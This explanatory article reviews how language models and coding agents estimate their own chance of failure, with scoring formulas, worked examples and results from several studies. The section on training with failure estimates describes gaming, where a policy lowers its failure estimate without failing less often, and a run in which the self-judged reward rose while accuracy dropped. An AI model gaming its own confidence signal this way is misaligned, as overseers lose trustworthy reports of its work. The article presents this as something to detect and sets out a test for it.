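# Outcome-trained and self-predicted failure estimates in learned systems

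## What a failure estimate is and how it is tested

A failure estimate is a number from 0 to 1 giving the probability that a system fails at a task. If a coding agent's failure estimate is 0.3 on each of a hundred bug reports, and the estimates are accurate, the agent should fail on about thirty of them. Much of the literature instead reports confidence, the probability of success, which is one minus the failure estimate.

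Failure estimates matter because a learned system's wrong answers tend to look like its right ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time, but only one has confidence that tracks its correctness. Users of that model can look for errors among its low-confidence answers, while users of the other can't tell where to look. For agents, which work through a task over many steps by running commands or operating software, an estimate can also determine whether the agent continues, checks its work or hands over to a person. Forecasters had the same problem earlier, and researchers now grade language models with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorology journal in 1950.

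### The machine-learning terms

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, a word or piece of a word. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between taking in the text and producing the token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what the network computes.

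In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, makes several attempts at a task. A formula gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. The reward may come from checking whether an attempt is correct, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running tests on a program. It may also come from the model's own outputs, such as its certainty about its answer or the agreement among several of its answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this second kind of reward intrinsic.

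### Before, during and after an attempt

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity to be estimated as the probability that an agent built on a particular model succeeds at a task, given some state of information. The information available to the estimating agent depended on when it made the estimate. Before the attempt, it had the task description and read-only access to the code. During the attempt, it had the partial record at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it had the finished patch.

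A failure estimate can become less accurate with more information. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser. Before any work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, with a note that the biggest risk was finding the exact name of a Chromium setting. Once the patch could be inspected, it looked sensible, and the estimate rose to 82%. The estimated chance of failure had therefore fallen from 0.55 to 0.18, but the patch failed.

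Estimates made early in an attempt, partway through, and after it ends inform different decisions. An early estimate can help set the number of turns and the thinking effort, or decide whether to escalate to a stronger model (*Blind Spots*, 2026). An estimate made afterward helps a team choose which finished work a person should review. An estimate made partway through can be used to stop an attempt that is likely to fail, but it could refer to either the current step being right or the whole attempt succeeding. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, chooses the second meaning, so the agent's confidence at step t should equal the probability that the whole attempt succeeds given everything so far. He argues that long tasks can be completed in many ways, so several actions may be correct at any step and only the final outcome gives a clear label.

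### Four ways to make an estimate

A failure estimate can come from the system itself or from a separate predictor. Either may or may not have been trained on outcome labels, which are records of which attempts succeeded and which failed, as determined by something outside the system. Discussions often confuse where an estimate comes from with whether its producer was trained on outcomes, and it is easy to assume wrongly that a model's own estimate must be untrained and a separate predictor must be trained.

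*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests all four combinations on one target, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The target answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and a judge model with access to the correct answers supplied the labels. The other predictor in the table, Llama3.1-8B, is a model of similar size from Meta.

| | No training on outcomes | Training on outcome labels |
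|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Qwen2.5-7B gets a yes-or-no question about its own correctness; the probability of "yes" is its confidence | The researchers first fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on thousands of its own answers, each marked right or wrong |
| A separate predictor | Llama3.1-8B gets the question about Qwen2.5-7B's correctness | The researchers first fine-tune Llama3.1-8B on Qwen2.5-7B's marked answers |

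Researchers call the probability of "yes" in the table P(True), and they call a percentage that the model writes out verbalised confidence. Self-predicted estimates in the strict sense are in the top left cell, and outcome-trained estimators are in the right-hand column. The top right cell also includes the mixed case, used by Hathidara, in which a model states its own estimate and reinforcement learning rewards that statement according to the outcome.

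Some methods are hard to classify as self-predicted or outcome-trained. Kaddour and colleagues took their estimates from a second agent running on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, so "the system itself" means the same weights with a different prompt and different information. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a model's estimate draws on a stored record of its own graded past episodes, while its weights stay fixed. That method still counts as outcome-trained because recorded successes and failures determine the estimate.

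### Scoring the estimates

A good estimator has two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that estimates match frequencies, so 30% of the tasks with a failure estimate of 30% fail. Discrimination means that failures tend to receive higher estimates than successes, regardless of how high the estimates are overall. Three scores are in common use. In their formulas, eᵢ is the failure estimate for task i, yᵢ is 1 if the system fails that task and 0 if it succeeds, and N is the number of tasks.

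Expected calibration error, or ECE, starts by sorting the tasks into groups with similar estimates, often ten bins of equal width. For each group k, with nₖ tasks, it takes the gap between the mean estimate ēₖ and the actual failure rate ȳₖ, and then averages the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |ēₖ − ȳₖ|

A value of zero is perfect. The value depends somewhat on where the bins fall, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

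AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn failure has a higher failure estimate than a randomly drawn success, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = (pairs with the failure higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (failures × successes)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The formula should include half credit for ties, which are common with language models because they often repeat a few round percentages. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) omits the half credit and, taken literally, would give a constant estimate a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

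The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (eᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks and fails 40 of them. Estimator A assigns every task a 10% chance of failure, and B assigns every task 40%. C assigns 10% to half the tasks, of which 5 fail, and 70% to the other half, of which 35 fail. D halves C's estimates, to 5% and 35%.

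| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% throughout | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B: 40% throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| C: 10% or 70% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| D: 5% or 35% | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

A's Brier score is the average of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for each of the 40 failures and 0.01 for each of the 60 successes, which is 0.33. C's AUROC compares every failure with every success, which makes 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. The failure has the higher estimate in 35 × 45 = 1,575 pairs, and the two tie in 750. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81.

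B and C have the same ECE because both are perfectly calibrated, but B gives every task the same estimate, so it can't help decide which task to check. Anyone who knows the overall failure rate can build B. AUROC ignores calibration, so A and B get the same score although A is thirty points too low, and C and D also get the same score. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking but combines them into one figure. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Here the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score of a constant estimate at the true failure rate. Miscalibration raises the score (by 0.09 for A and 0.06 for D), and resolution, the separation of risky tasks from safe ones, lowers it (by 0.09 for both C and D). B and D therefore get similar scores, although B's fault is that it doesn't separate tasks and D's is that it is miscalibrated.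 The uncertainty also changes with the failure rate. For a system that fails only 5 tasks in 100, a constant estimate of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.05, far better than C's, without ranking the tasks at all. Brier scores are therefore safe to compare only across estimators for the same system on the same tasks.

Real estimators can also have a low calibration error and still rank outcomes poorly. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, reviewed finished patches and gave them a mean 73% chance of success, but 35% worked. The ECE was 0.42, the AUROC was 0.58 and the Brier score was 0.40, while a constant estimate at the true rate would have had a Brier score of 0.23. Platt scaling, a simple recalibration that maps old estimates to new ones along a smooth curve, cut the ECE to 0.01. It could not have improved the ranking, because it keeps the estimates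 in the same order. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.46 to 0.70.

Hathidara points out that an estimate made during an attempt can rank a step correctly because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or just because the episode is near its end. In his three text-based test environments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, matching or beating the trained agent's confidence in two of the three. A stricter test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and step.

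The last notion is the proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, write a rule as two functions of the stated confidence c: a reward f(c) if the answer is correct and g(c) if it is wrong. When the true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c), and the rule is strictly proper if c = p is always the single best choice. The Brier score passes. With a true failure probability q and an estimate e, its expected value is

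q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e² = (e − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term depends on the estimate, so the minimum is at e = q. Absolute error looks like a harmless substitute and fails. If q is 0.3, an estimate of 0.3 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while an estimate of 0 has only 0.30, so the rule favours pushing every number to an extreme. This is why rewards built from scoring rules usually start from squared or logarithmic error.

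### When the estimate falls and the failures do not

People can read a failure estimate, act on it or train on it. Reading it changes nothing in the system. Acting on it means applying a rule to the number, such as handing over every task with an estimate above 0.5, and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, abstaining on the 10% of episodes with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 points on agent tasks. But if someone runs twenty attempts and keeps the one with the lowest failure estimate, that estimate will tend to be too low.

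Training on a failure estimate means including it in the reward, so that the algorithm changes the policy to lower the estimate. This differs from fitting an estimator to outcomes, which pushes the estimate towards accuracy. When the estimate is in the reward, it can fall because the policy fails less often, or because the policy's outputs change so that failed attempts receive low estimates, which is gaming. The reward is the same in both cases.

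To test for gaming, researchers run the policy at intervals during training on a fixed set of held-out tasks, and plot the mean failure estimate next to the share of tasks the policy fails. If the mean estimate falls and the failure rate does not fall with it, the training is gaming the estimate. The gap between them has to grow during training, because many models are overconfident before anyone trains them on the estimate. In the worked example, training that lowered B's estimates from 40% to 10% while the policy still failed 40 tasks would produce exactly A. ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30 but AUROC would stay at 0.5, so a project that tracked only AUROC would miss the gaming.

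Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, plotted reward and accuracy for a small model trained on grade-school maths. The reward was the model's own log-probability of "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. At first both rose, with accuracy going from roughly 30% to over 90%. When the researchers kept training well past that point, the reward continued to rise but accuracy dropped sharply. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a run that used a reward for agent behaviour rather than a failure estimate. The training score stayed at about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

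The second curve requires outcome labels, and people often train on an estimate because those labels are scarce. But the test needs only a modest sample. With 400 labelled tasks and a failure rate of 40%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

The curves can also diverge because training changes the system, and an estimator fitted to an earlier version may no longer suit it. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, looked at questions that one saved version of a model answered correctly and another answered wrongly. On those questions, estimators trained on earlier versions did worse than estimators trained on the later versions themselves. A comparison run that leaves the estimate out of the reward helps separate the two explanations, because a gap that opens in that run cannot come from the reward's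 pressure on the estimate.

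## How models estimate their own failures without outcome training

A language model can estimate how likely it is to fail without being trained on past results. The estimate can come from the probabilities the model computes while answering, from its response to a follow-up question about the answer, or from comparing its answers across several runs. Four methods are common, and each produces a confidence.

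| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The question | The probability of the tokens in the answer | None, but needs access to token probabilities |
| P(True) | The question and a proposed answer | The probability of "true" or "yes" | One short call, plus access to token probabilities |
| Verbalised confidence | The question and a request for a number | A written percentage or a phrase such as "very high" | A few more tokens, or a second call |
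| Agreement among samples | The same question, several times | The share of new answers that match the original | One complete attempt per sample |

Answer-token probability works best when every possible answer is a single token, such as the letter of an exam option. In free text, it measures confidence in a particular wording. If a model gives "Washington" a probability of 50% and "George Washington" 40%, it has put 90% on the right person, but neither wording scores above 50%. Length makes this worse because the probabilities of all the tokens are multiplied together, so a correct program of a few hundred tokens can have a probability close to zero.

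P(True) avoids the wording problem because it uses the probability of a single token, however long the answer is. But the same weights produce and check the answer, so a false fact stored in them can both cause a wrong answer and lead the model to judge it correct.

Verbalised confidence works with any model that accepts text, including models whose developers don't release token probabilities. But the model generates the percentage as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, warn that the percentage may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty".

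Agreement starts from the original answer, draws K more answers to the same question and counts the matches:

confidence = (number of matching answers) / K

Estimating failure from agreement between repeated samples works if a model without the right answer gives a different wrong one each time. It can't detect a mistake that every sample shares. If a model names the same wrong author on every run, agreement is 100% and the failure estimate is zero, however many samples are drawn. The estimate is also coarse, since three extra samples allow only four values. The method also requires a rule for what counts as a match. Meyer and colleagues compared normalised text, while the related semantic entropy method groups answers by meaning first. Sampling takes much longer for agents because each sample is a whole attempt, which took up to about 15 minutes in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues.

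### The original P(True) experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested four language models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. Almost all of their tests used pure language models, which had been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

When the prompt for a multiple-choice question listed the options with letters, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to those letters, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with few-shot prompting, which puts some solved examples before the question.

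But choosing among listed options only requires comparing them. To test whether a model could judge an answer separately, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and the 52-billion-weight model chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 examples. Results were better when the prompt gave a question and one proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. On a mix of correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

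The P(True) procedure applies this format to the model's own output. The model answers a question, and software pastes the answer into a true-or-false prompt and reads the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, a word-prediction task, grade-school maths and short Python programs. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With a few examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. The examples improved the overall level of the estimates more than their ranking.

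The examples in the prompt came from the same test as the questions and included their correct labels. The well-calibrated version of P(True) therefore used a few outcome labels, although the model wasn't trained on them. The zero-shot version is closer to a purely self-predicted estimate, but it was weaker.

Models of every size were worse at judging their own answers than at judging answers from smaller models, possibly because a model's own mistakes lie close to the line between what it would accept and reject. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks, but less on maths and programs. This method combines P(True) with agreement, since the model can check whether its answers conflict.

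The same paper also trained a separate predictor, P(IK), on which questions the model could answer, which makes that part an outcome-trained method.

### Training models as assistants

Most people now use models trained further to follow instructions. Kadavath and colleagues briefly checked one such model, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly over tokens, largely fixed the problem on three tests. The researchers cautioned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

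*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures how much instruction tuning harms confidence estimates in six open models. It compares each base model with its instruction-tuned version, and runs the tuned version with and without its chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. The models answered MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and their confidence was the probability they gave each option's letter.

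| ECE on MMLU | Base model | Instruction-tuned, no chat template | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but added 0.13 to the expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat template added another 0.03. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, citing Leng and colleagues, suggest that one cause may be that the reward models used in this training give higher scores to confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are right.

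Asking models for their confidence explicitly did not close the gap. With the chat template, the ECE of P(True) ranged from 0.11 to 0.65 across the six models, and the ECE of written percentages from 0.41 to 0.71. These figures look worse than they would in most other studies because the researchers asked for a separate confidence in each of the four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that rated every option at 75% would have an ECE of 0.50. The letter probabilities have an advantage here because they must sum to 100% across the four options, while a model can write "80%" for all four. Tian and colleagues had earlier found written confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. This experiment doesn't refute that finding, because the two kinds of number were constrained differently.

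### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then varied who appeared to have given the answer. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. The model then gave its confidence that the answer was correct.

Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for written percentages and 27 for phrases on a scale from "very low" to "very high". ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The models were overconfident in both positions, but more so in the assistant's turn. Their separate confidences in the four options should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, the average sum across models was between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between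 135% and 243% in the user's message.

The effect was usually smaller on grade-school maths, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options, where the average increases ranged from 8 to 20 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed the effect on MMLU, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

The researchers call this ownership bias and suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. In the main experiment, though, they placed all four options in the assistant's turn one after another, including options the model would never have chosen, so they measured the effect of where the text appears. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would be expected to produce the opposite result by raising confidence in the user's answers.

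One simple proposed remedy is to paste the model's answer into a new user message before asking how confident the model is in it. This lowers the confidence estimates, and because these models were overconfident, it also lowers the calibration error. It is less clear whether it helps a model separate right answers from wrong ones. The confidence distributions for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, although the models gave some wrong answers a confidence near 0% when the answer was in the user's message and up to 60% when it was in the assistant's turn.

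### Trivia questions in 2026

Meyer and colleagues published the most favourable recent numbers in September 2026. They put 100 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA to two models, DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first gave a short answer and a confidence together. A second call asked for P(True) on that answer, and three more calls asked the question again to measure agreement. The researchers had no access to token probabilities, so the model wrote out P(True) as a number, whereas the 2022 P(True) was a token probability.

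| | DeepSeek Flash, AUROC | DeepSeek Flash, Brier | Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |

Both models ranked their answers well, and the method that used the least compute was among the best. Agreement between samples did much worse. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. An error with unanimous support can at best tie with a correct answer, and a tie earns half credit in the AUROC, so DeepSeek's agreement score could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × ½) / 9, or 0.78. It reached 0.765. Averaging agreement with the stated confidence gave no reliable improvement for either model.

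DeepSeek's P(True) ranked answers well but was underconfident, averaging 78% while the model was right 91% of the time. Always predicting DeepSeek's true error rate would have given a Brier score of 0.083, better than P(True)'s 0.132.

The wording of the question also affected the estimates. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for P(True) again, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The average change was between 0.04 and 0.08. If a system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the rest to a person, the wording alone would have changed the decision for between 4% and 9% of answers. Rewording also affected ranking. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two rewordings lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. The researchers did not repeat this test on the confidence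 given with the answer.

All of these AUROCs are rough because there are so few errors. DeepSeek made nine, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change its score by a ninth, or 0.11. Sonnet's scores of 0.937 and 0.959 are not meaningfully different. The gap between agreement and the other methods is larger, and much of it comes from the unanimous errors.

Checking the labels also changed the results. Automatic matching had marked several correct answers as wrong, for instance when the model wrote "Hazell" and the reference answer was "James Hazell". After the researchers inspected every apparent error and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. Marking a correct answer as wrong makes a model that was confident in it look overconfident. The researchers inspected only the apparent errors, so a wrong answer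 that matching had accepted would still count as correct.

Meyer and colleagues also tested longer text by having DeepSeek Flash write five factual claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for every claim. Of the 88 claims that could be settled using Wikipedia, 83 were supported and five contradicted. The average confidence was 92% for supported claims and 83% for contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.88, but five errors are too few to draw a firm conclusion from it.

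### Coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. A second agent reviewed each finished patch and gave its confidence that the patch was correct. It did this with a standard prompt and with an adversarial version that included instructions to look for bugs, gaps and edge cases first. Each cell below shows the mean confidence followed by the AUROC.

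| Model | Actual success rate | Before the attempt | After, standard review | After, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%; 0.62 | 73%; 0.58 | 61%; 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%; 0.64 | 61%; 0.55 | 47%; 0.64 |

Every mean estimate of success was far above the actual success rate, and the estimates ranked tasks only a little better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average chance of success of 99% before starting, so its estimates could not separate easy tasks from hard ones. For all three models, always estimating the true failure rate would have given a better Brier score than the model's best in these conditions.

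In all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better by AUROC than standard reviews of finished patches. The intervals around the AUROCs are about 0.25 wide, so no single difference is significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewing agent from how hard the task was.

The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest ECE of the three conditions for every model. One patch that failed had added a missing field to a list of fields that a library catalogue should fetch. In the standard review, the model gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. In the bug-finding review, the model noticed that a later function would still drop the field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Bug-finding reviews cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

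The prompt could improve calibration by helping agents spot faults or simply by lowering every estimate. If agents were spotting faults, their confidence should fall more on failed patches than on working ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt only lowered its estimates overall, which the simple recalibration described earlier did much better. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These larger drops on failed patches would mean the agents found real problems, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

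Estimates made partway through an attempt show that a low ECE can be misleading. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. At some of these points the ECE was lower than under the bug-finding prompt, but only because average confidence had moved closer to the success rate, and Claude's then fell below it. Confidence fell by similar amounts on attempts that later succeeded and attempts that later failed, and the AUROC at the last checkpoint was 0.52 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT. Gemini's AUROC, by contrast, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the attempt went on, although its estimates stayed much too high.

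Asking several models instead of one didn't prevent shared mistakes. Before the attempt, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Bug-finding reviews cut agreement to 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

A bias toward its own work doesn't explain the reviewing agent's overconfidence here either. The agent received the patch as another agent's work, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own model's patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Confidence was too high for every pairing of reviewer and patch author.

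### Predicting success when failure costs money

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested more models in three coding experiments, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In the simplest experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted the tasks. The researchers switched off extended reasoning to keep the models from silently solving a task before giving an estimate.

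All of the models were overconfident, even though the prompt had warned them that a wrong prediction of success would lead to a very costly mistake. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking. Only the Claude family showed a trend towards improvement on both, and it started from lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models.

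The next experiment tied the estimates to payoffs. A model received nine work contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks that all the original models had solved and tasks that all of them had failed, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. A perfect predictor would accept half the contracts and average $0.50 per contract offered. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, so only the estimate on the first contract was made without outcome information.

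Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned close to nothing. Every model's average confidence remained above 50%, although it would fail half of the tasks. The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and their ability to tell good contracts from bad ones improved only slightly.

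Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions were related to their stated probabilities. For each model and each level of past profit, they looked for a threshold probability above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions, and the models chose roughly as a cautious decision-maker would if it believed the stated probabilities. This is some evidence that models act on the confidence they state. It also means that inflated estimates led directly to bad decisions.

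For longer tasks, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of solving the problem. Only four of the ten were significantly better at ranking problems by likelihood of success after submitting their work than after the first call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved the ranking, but then rose slowly on the others too, which undid the improvement. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

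This conflicts with the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, where Claude's confidence fell during the attempt. The two experiments used different models and benchmarks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work, in the same conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the record. A model that judges work more favourably when it appears in its own turn would produce a difference in this direction, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

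All of these agents belong to earlier model generations. OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026, when *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Developers report related measures for the models in between. Anthropic describes hallucination, or stating false things as fact, as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. *GPT 5.5*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that overconfident answers rose in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 on traffic resembling real use. OpenAI thinks false positives in its test may explain the rise, but Mowshowitz would assume the worst until OpenAI has checked. Neither measure is a calibration result, because a model can make fewer false statements and still give the remaining ones a confidence of 95%.

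### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about whether models are overconfident or underconfident comes from how hard the tasks are. DeepSeek Flash's P(True) averaged 78% on trivia, but it was right 91% of the time, so it was underconfident by 13 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence averaged 73% in standard reviews of patches, but its patches worked 35% of the time, so it was overconfident by 38 points. If models tend to give numbers in the same high range whatever the task, they will look well calibrated on easy tests and badly overconfident on hard ones.

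Difficulty alone can't explain the gap in ranking, since AUROC measures only how well the estimates separate successes from failures. The confidence that models gave with their trivia answers had AUROCs of about 0.95, while the coding agents' estimates in the table above had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64. A trivia answer usually depends on one fact, which the model has either learned or not. A patch depends on many details that have to work together, and a wrong patch can look much like a right one. The original P(True) experiments support this explanation, because seeing several of its own answers helped a model less on maths and programs than on short answers. But the trivia and agent studies used different models, and the trivia results rest on 17 errors in total, so the true gap could be much smaller.

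Changing the prompt mostly raises or lowers a model's estimates overall, with smaller and less certain effects on how it ranks them. Rewording the question shifted estimates by 4 to 8 points, moving the answer to the user's message lowered them by 8 to 27 on average, and telling the agent to look for bugs lowered them by 12 to 15. Without outcome labels, there is no way to tell which prompt is best calibrated or when to stop lowering the estimates. The bug-finding prompt left GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates 26 points too high, while the estimates from late in Claude's attempts were 10 points too low.

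## How estimators are trained on recorded outcomes

To build an outcome-trained estimator, researchers record a system's successes and failures and fit a predictor to them.

### The procedure

1. Choose tasks like the ones the system will face in use.
2. Run the system on each task, several times if its results vary. Store whatever the estimator will take as input, such as the question, the answer or the activations.
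3. Label each attempt a success or a failure, using a checker that the system doesn't control, such as a test suite, a list of known answers or a person.
4. Split the records by task into parts for fitting, recalibration and testing, so that all attempts at one task stay together.
5. Fit the estimator on the first part by minimising the cross-entropy or squared error between its estimates and the labels.
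6. Recalibrate the estimates on the second part.
7. Test on the third part, and also on kinds of task that the fitting data didn't include.
8. Go back to step 2 whenever the system's weights, prompt or tools change.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) followed most of these steps with six open language models of 7 or 13 billion weights. They drew about 20,000 examples from 16 benchmark datasets. A stronger language model graded free-text answers, and the researchers checked its grades against human ones. They set aside 2,000 examples for temperature scaling, which divides an estimator's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Training on a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods they compared.

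If the system's answers to the same question can vary, one attempt is weak evidence of how likely it is to fail. Kadavath and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the estimator's training data 20 times with the label "knows" and 10 times with the label "doesn't know".

The split in step 4 matters because attempts at the same task resemble each other, so with a random split an estimator can score well by recognising tasks from the fitting data. The score can also depend on the kind of disturbance used in the test. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) fitted a probe to pick out the last 15 steps before a failure. It used activations from OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, recorded while a black rectangle hid part of the camera image. The probe's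 AUROC was 0.972 on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and kind of disturbance. It was 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead, with the same tasks and starting positions. Mahato and Ren did not test new tasks, which could have lowered the AUROC further.

### Why fitting moves estimates towards real frequencies

The cross-entropy of an estimate e on one record, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, is

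−[y log e + (1 − y) log(1 − e)]

Suppose many tasks give the estimator the same input, so it has to give them all the same estimate, and the system fails a share q of them. The average loss is then −[q log e + (1 − q) log(1 − e)], and its slope is

(e − q) / [e(1 − e)]

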